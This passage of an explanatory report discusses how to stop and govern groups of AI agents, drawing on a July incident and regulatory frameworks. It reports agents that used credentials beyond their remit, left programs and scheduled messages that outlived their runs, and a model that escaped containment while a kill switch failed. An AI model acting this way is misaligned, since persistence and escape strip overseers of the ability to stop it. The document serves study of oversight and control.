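None of these is reliable alone. When Hugging Face revoked the July agents' credentials, one agent told the board that its access no longer worked. Another assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Replacing the store on 6 July had wiped the earlier messages, but agents were communicating again within two days.

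On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI ended the runs, prevented new ones from starting, disabled the board, removed the agents' accounts and cut off network access. Preventing new runs is easy to overlook. At Socket, for example, a timer starts each maintenance agent, so ending the current agents would achieve little unless someone also turned off the timer.

A company can detect a problem quickly and still fail to stop it. In September, a model that OpenAI was training found a way onto the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. A company can find such faults earlier if it regularly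 practises stopping its agents.

### Work that outlives the agents

An agent's work can continue after the agent has stopped. Some July agents set up automatic messages to send information to the board after they had submitted their answers and ended. Others left a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new commands. Ending the agents' processes at OpenAI would not have removed that program.

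Access can last even longer. On 9 July, the store issued agents with access tokens valid for a year, although their runs lasted only days. It is safer for access, scheduled jobs and claims on tasks to expire unless an authorised system renews them. If access lasts an hour, people can end all of it within an hour by stopping the renewals, even without a complete list of what the agents hold.

Without such limits, people can stop only the agents they know are running. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it later found another version running and shut that down on 29 July.

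A few agents left running may be enough to restart a group. If a stop reaches 95% of 1,200 agents, 60 are left, more than the 53 that had posted on the July board in its first three hours. People also have to decide what to do with the group's records, because a readable board lets the remaining agents pick up where the others stopped, but deleting it destroys evidence. Taking the store offline while preserving its contents, as OpenAI did on 5 July, avoids both problems.

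### When stopping does harm

Some agents run services that people depend on. If the online shop halts its agents halfway through changing the tax rules, customers may pay the wrong amount until someone finishes the job. A hospital that suddenly switched off the agents that schedule surgery could do much more harm.

The decision to pause depends on how the costs compare. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm from letting the activity continue, and F the cost of pausing for a false alarm. Assuming that a pause prevents the harm, it is worthwhile if:

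p × H > (1 − p) × F

Suppose that pausing an evaluation unnecessarily costs $10,000 and that ignoring a real attack costs $1 million. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 1%, which supports OpenAI's rule of pausing unless staff can show that an alert is false. If an unnecessary pause cost as much as ignoring a real attack, the chance would have to be above 50%.

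Operators can lower F by planning for a partial stop. The shop could first block payments and changes to its code while letting agents finish answering customers' questions. It could also keep an earlier version of the tax software ready, along with staff who can run it. A partial stop is less suitable when nobody knows which agents are involved, because an agent that seems harmless may be helping the others.

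After the September escape, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days, despite the large cost. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to pause again as AI develops. A company that can only pause everything at once may hesitate when an alert is uncertain, so the ability to stop one type of run could make people more willing to act.

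### When nobody owns all the agents

In July, OpenAI owned all the agents, but they used systems belonging to several companies. They ran some of their work on a customer's account at the cloud company Modal and kept files in an account at another company. Hugging Face could revoke its own credentials and ask Modal to cut off the customer's account, but only OpenAI could end the agents' runs.

The two companies took several days to connect their investigations. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had seen the address of OpenAI's store during its own investigation.

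If the agents had belonged to ten companies, no single company could have stopped them all. Each could have shut down its own agents, and the owners of the affected systems could have blocked the agents' access. For this to happen quickly, the companies would need to know which agents belonged to which company and whom to call at night, and to have agreed beforehand on what evidence justifies a stop. Without that agreement, a company that profits from its agents' work may take a long time to be convinced to stop them.

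Still, the owner of a system can protect it without the others' agreement. Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before anyone there knew whose they were.

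## Should every group of agents have a commander who answers for it?

OpenAI had trouble stopping the July agents partly because nobody, human or AI, was in charge of them as a group. One remedy would be to require every group to have a lead agent that the others obey and, above it, a named person who answers for everything the group does.

### The case for a commander

Naming a commander makes it clear whose job it is to act, so the commander can't assume the decision belongs to somebody else. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, they may not have known whether the decision was theirs.

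A commander who answers for the group would also make liability simpler. A company that loses data to a group of 1,200 agents may never find out which of them did the damage, and some failures have no single cause. With a commander, the company only has to show that the group did it. Being liable also gives the commander a good reason to demand clear records, or a smaller group, before the work begins.

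In other fields, the law already makes one person answerable for work that many people do. A ship has a master, a drug company in the EU needs a "qualified person" to certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale, and British banks must name a senior manager for each of their main activities. These people can ask questions about any of the work and refuse to let it go ahead, even though they don't watch all of it.

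### The case against

A human commander who has to approve everything becomes a bottleneck, because one person can review only a tiny share of what 1,200 agents decide. An AI lead can read faster than a person, but attackers also have more to gain by taking it over. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any particular agent in a group of 50. If the agents are peers, the attacker will probably control at most one of them. If 49 of them obey a lead, the attacker has a 1% chance of controlling the whole group.

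A rule that every group must have a lead agent would also not have covered the July group. OpenAI meant to run tens of thousands of isolated agents, so it had no group to appoint a leader for. But it could have named a person to answer for the whole evaluation, whether or not the agents were supposed to interact. The argument for a named human is therefore much stronger than that for a lead agent.

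The named human may end up with the blame despite having had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a partial example. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking on its self-driving test cars and relied on a human operator to step in. The operator, who was watching a video, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had designed a system that depended on a bored person staying alert.

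People normally blame someone only if that person could have known what was happening and could have changed it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave a "responsibility gap", because sometimes nobody meets both conditions. Naming a commander makes someone formally responsible, but it closes the gap only if that person has the information, time and power to act.

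### What EU law assumes

The EU's AI Act requires human overseers but not a commander. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily;
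- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Several people can share this role. For some uses of remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately.

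These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so they would not apply to the online shop's tax repair. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Suppose that, after these dates, agents from three firms handle loan applications. A data firm's agent reports each applicant's income, a security firm's agent checks for fraud, and a bank's agent decides who gets a loan. The data firm's agent then switches from annual to monthly income. The fraud agent reads this as a fall of more than 90% in everyone's income and flags the applications as suspicious, and the bank's agent turns them down.

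The bank's duties are fairly clear. As the deployer of a high-risk system, it needs people who can override the refusals and suspend the system. If it built the agent itself, it is also the provider and has to design the agent to make those interventions possible. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs from them. Rejected applicants can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision.

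It is much less clear who has to oversee the three agents together. The Act regulates "AI systems" but has no specific test for when agents from different firms form one system. If they do, one of the firms must be that system's provider, perhaps the bank because it combined the agents. If they don't, each firm answers only for its own agent, and the Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. Nobody would then be required to have a way to stop all three.

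The Act doesn't settle who compensates the applicants either. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. New EU rules on defective products, including software, can make several companies jointly liable for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. But the rules apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, not to the cost of a refused loan. Data protection law may be more useful. If several companies share responsibility for damage from the same unlawful processing of personal data, an applicant can claim the full amount from any of them.

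### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's digital ministry described its January guidance as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, it added a section on the risks of groups of agents.

The current version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the technology and media regulator IMDA, describes agents that work in sequence, agents under a supervising agent, and swarms whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. IMDA considers no arrangement right for every job and does not require a lead agent. It holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, remain accountable. It also wants each agent to have an identity tied to a supervising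 agent, a human user or a department. A tie to a supervising agent is weak unless that agent is itself tied to a person, because an agent can't answer for anything in court.

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also recommends monitoring the approvers, for example by measuring how often they overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. Such monitoring would have picked out the reviewer at Socket who never asked for a revision. For agents from other companies, IMDA mainly recommends clear contracts, more disclosure from suppliers and tighter limits on suppliers' agents that are hard to observe.

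In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began with technical standards. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) mentions multi-agent interactions only as a reason for research into identity and authentication.

The institute's later work covers groups directly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. A September executive order required federal agencies to use the term, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains.) The agencies define a control incident as "one or more" agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits.

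National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the advice that a company should start or resume a run only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk. The leaders answer for letting the agents run, but they don't have to direct them. The article also calls the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents, but Singapore's framework came nine months earlier.

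The definition may be awkward to apply inside a group, because an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. When one July agent talked another into a risky experiment, somebody would have had to decide whether the first agent counted as an adversary.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October, with ten principles from NIST and the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update reports that, under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. Tracing each of the July agents this way would have led to OpenAI, which would have shown who answers for them but not which agents led the others.

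| Document | Status | Does it cover groups? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | No separate rules for them | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties |
| IMDA's framework | Guidance | Yes, including swarms | The organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Voluntary | Yes | The operator, whose leadership approves each run |
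| Booth's principles | Guidance | Mainly one agent at a time | Whoever launched the agent |

In December, Parnes objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes is an executive at a security company that may have services to sell to those victims. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but a victim can't rely on a company to follow voluntary advice.

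### Can a military commander answer for a swarm?

Armies have some of the most developed rules for holding one person responsible for what others do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes that forces under her effective control commit because she failed to control them properly. This applies if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing crimes or about to, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or punish those crimes.

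This rule is hard to apply to AI agents. It applies when a subordinate has committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent, which the law attributes to people. A commander who sends out a swarm is more likely to answer for her own decision to use it, for example if she knew that it couldn't tell soldiers from civilians.

The same conditions still help test whether she can be a real commander. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* uses a mapping swarm to ask whether a swarm is one agent or many. Suppose the commander sends 50 drones to map an area. If each drone has its own section and one crashes, the map has a hole. In a self-healing swarm, the remaining drones divide the crashed drone's section among themselves, without a human directing their communication. The commander gets a complete map, but she can't know beforehand which drone will fly where.

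The commander can still have effective control if she sets the area and time limit in advance and the drones obey a recall. She doesn't need to predict every route, but she should know what tests of the swarm have shown, and she has to respond to warnings. If the drones crossed a border yesterday and do it again today, she can't claim she didn't know it could happen. She could then ground them, narrow their limits and report what happened.

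In 2018, the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander convicted over his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic. The majority found that the trial judges had, among other errors, not properly considered the difficulties he faced as a remote commander. The commander of a fast swarm might similarly argue that she had no time to intervene. According to the Australian article, checking safety-critical information can be too slow even when it takes only minutes or seconds. But if an army chooses a system that leaves its commander no time to intervene, the people who made that choice should answer for it.

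A group like the one in July would be far harder to command, because its members kept finding new channels, tools and targets that nobody had tested. An essay in War on the Rocks urges defence establishments to act before such swarms enter chains of command. It argues that humans may remain formally responsible while the practical ability to understand and intervene is spread across companies, operators and infrastructure.

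That describes the start of the July incident better than the weeks before it. After the alert of 27 June, a commander at OpenAI would have had a hard time arguing under a standard like Article 28's that she could not have known.

### Does oversight centred on humans fail?

In January 2026, Jeremiah Bohr went further and called it a category error to apply human-centred tools to coordination spread across many agents. He proposed "coordination transparency", which focuses on watching and steering what happens between agents rather than explaining individual outputs. Its four components are logs of interactions, live monitoring of coordination, "intervention hooks" where people can step in, and boundary conditions.

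The loan example shows why this could help. Each agent could accurately explain its own decision, but none of the explanations would reveal that the data firm had switched to monthly figures. A log of the messages between the agents would record the switch, and a live monitor might show a jump in refusals straight afterwards. The bank could use a hook to block the new figures. A boundary condition could pause all decisions if refusals doubled within an hour.

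But this is an argument against looking only at individual outputs, and Bohr wants to preserve democratic accountability. People still have to choose the boundaries and decide when to use a hook. As the June alert showed, seeing agents coordinate only helps if the danger is clear to someone with the authority to act. Researchers could test the proposal by giving some overseers the agents' explanations and others a live view of their messages, then comparing how quickly the two sets of overseers find and stop the same fault.

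### Dividing up the commander's job

One compromise is for a person to answer for the limits on a group, but not for each act within them. IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a company, sorted its IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. If the agent resets the wrong password, whoever set the limits has to justify letting it reset passwords, but doesn't have to explain that particular mistake.

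Dayos sorts requests one at a time, though. A group of agents would also need limits on what its members do in total.

British banking shows how such responsibility can work without requiring a person to foresee every fault. In 2018, customers of the bank TSB lost access to their accounts after the bank moved to a new computer system. Its then chief information officer was responsible for making sure the supplier behind the move was ready, and a regulator later fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise that supplier.

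When several companies are involved, the law could make them jointly liable. Suppose the three firms in the loan example cause €300,000 of damage, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the bank, 30% to the data firm and 20% to the security firm. If each owes only its own share and the security firm is bankrupt, the applicants lose €60,000. Under joint liability, they can claim the full amount from the bank, which must then recover what it can from the others. This gives the bank a strong reason to choose partners whose agents it can monitor. But joint liability could also make the richest company pay for faults it had no way to detect.

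Another option is to split the commander's powers between several people. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore does something like this for three agents that draft reports. One person answers for whether using the agents is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, developers maintain and monitor the system, and specialists approve the drafts. Ruan objects to agents that plan, carry out and evaluate their own work. The same objection applies to a human commander who sets the limits and then judges whether they were good enough.

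How the overseers combine their powers matters a great deal. Suppose that three people each have an independent 70% chance of noticing that a group is doing harm, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when it isn't:

| Who can stop the group | Chance of stopping real harm | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| Any two together | 78.4% | 0.7% |
| Only all three together | 34.3% | 0.01% |

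If a pause does little harm, letting any one of the three people stop the group is clearly best. Restarting it could require all three to agree. The risk is that each person leaves the decision to the others, as may have happened in June, so every power needs a named holder and a deputy for when that person is asleep.

None of these compromises requires a lead agent. Operators can appoint one if it improves the work, but either way a person should answer for starting the group, setting its limits and stopping it. If the agents belong to three firms, each firm would have to name its own responsible people, and all three would need to agree beforehand that any of them can halt the shared work.
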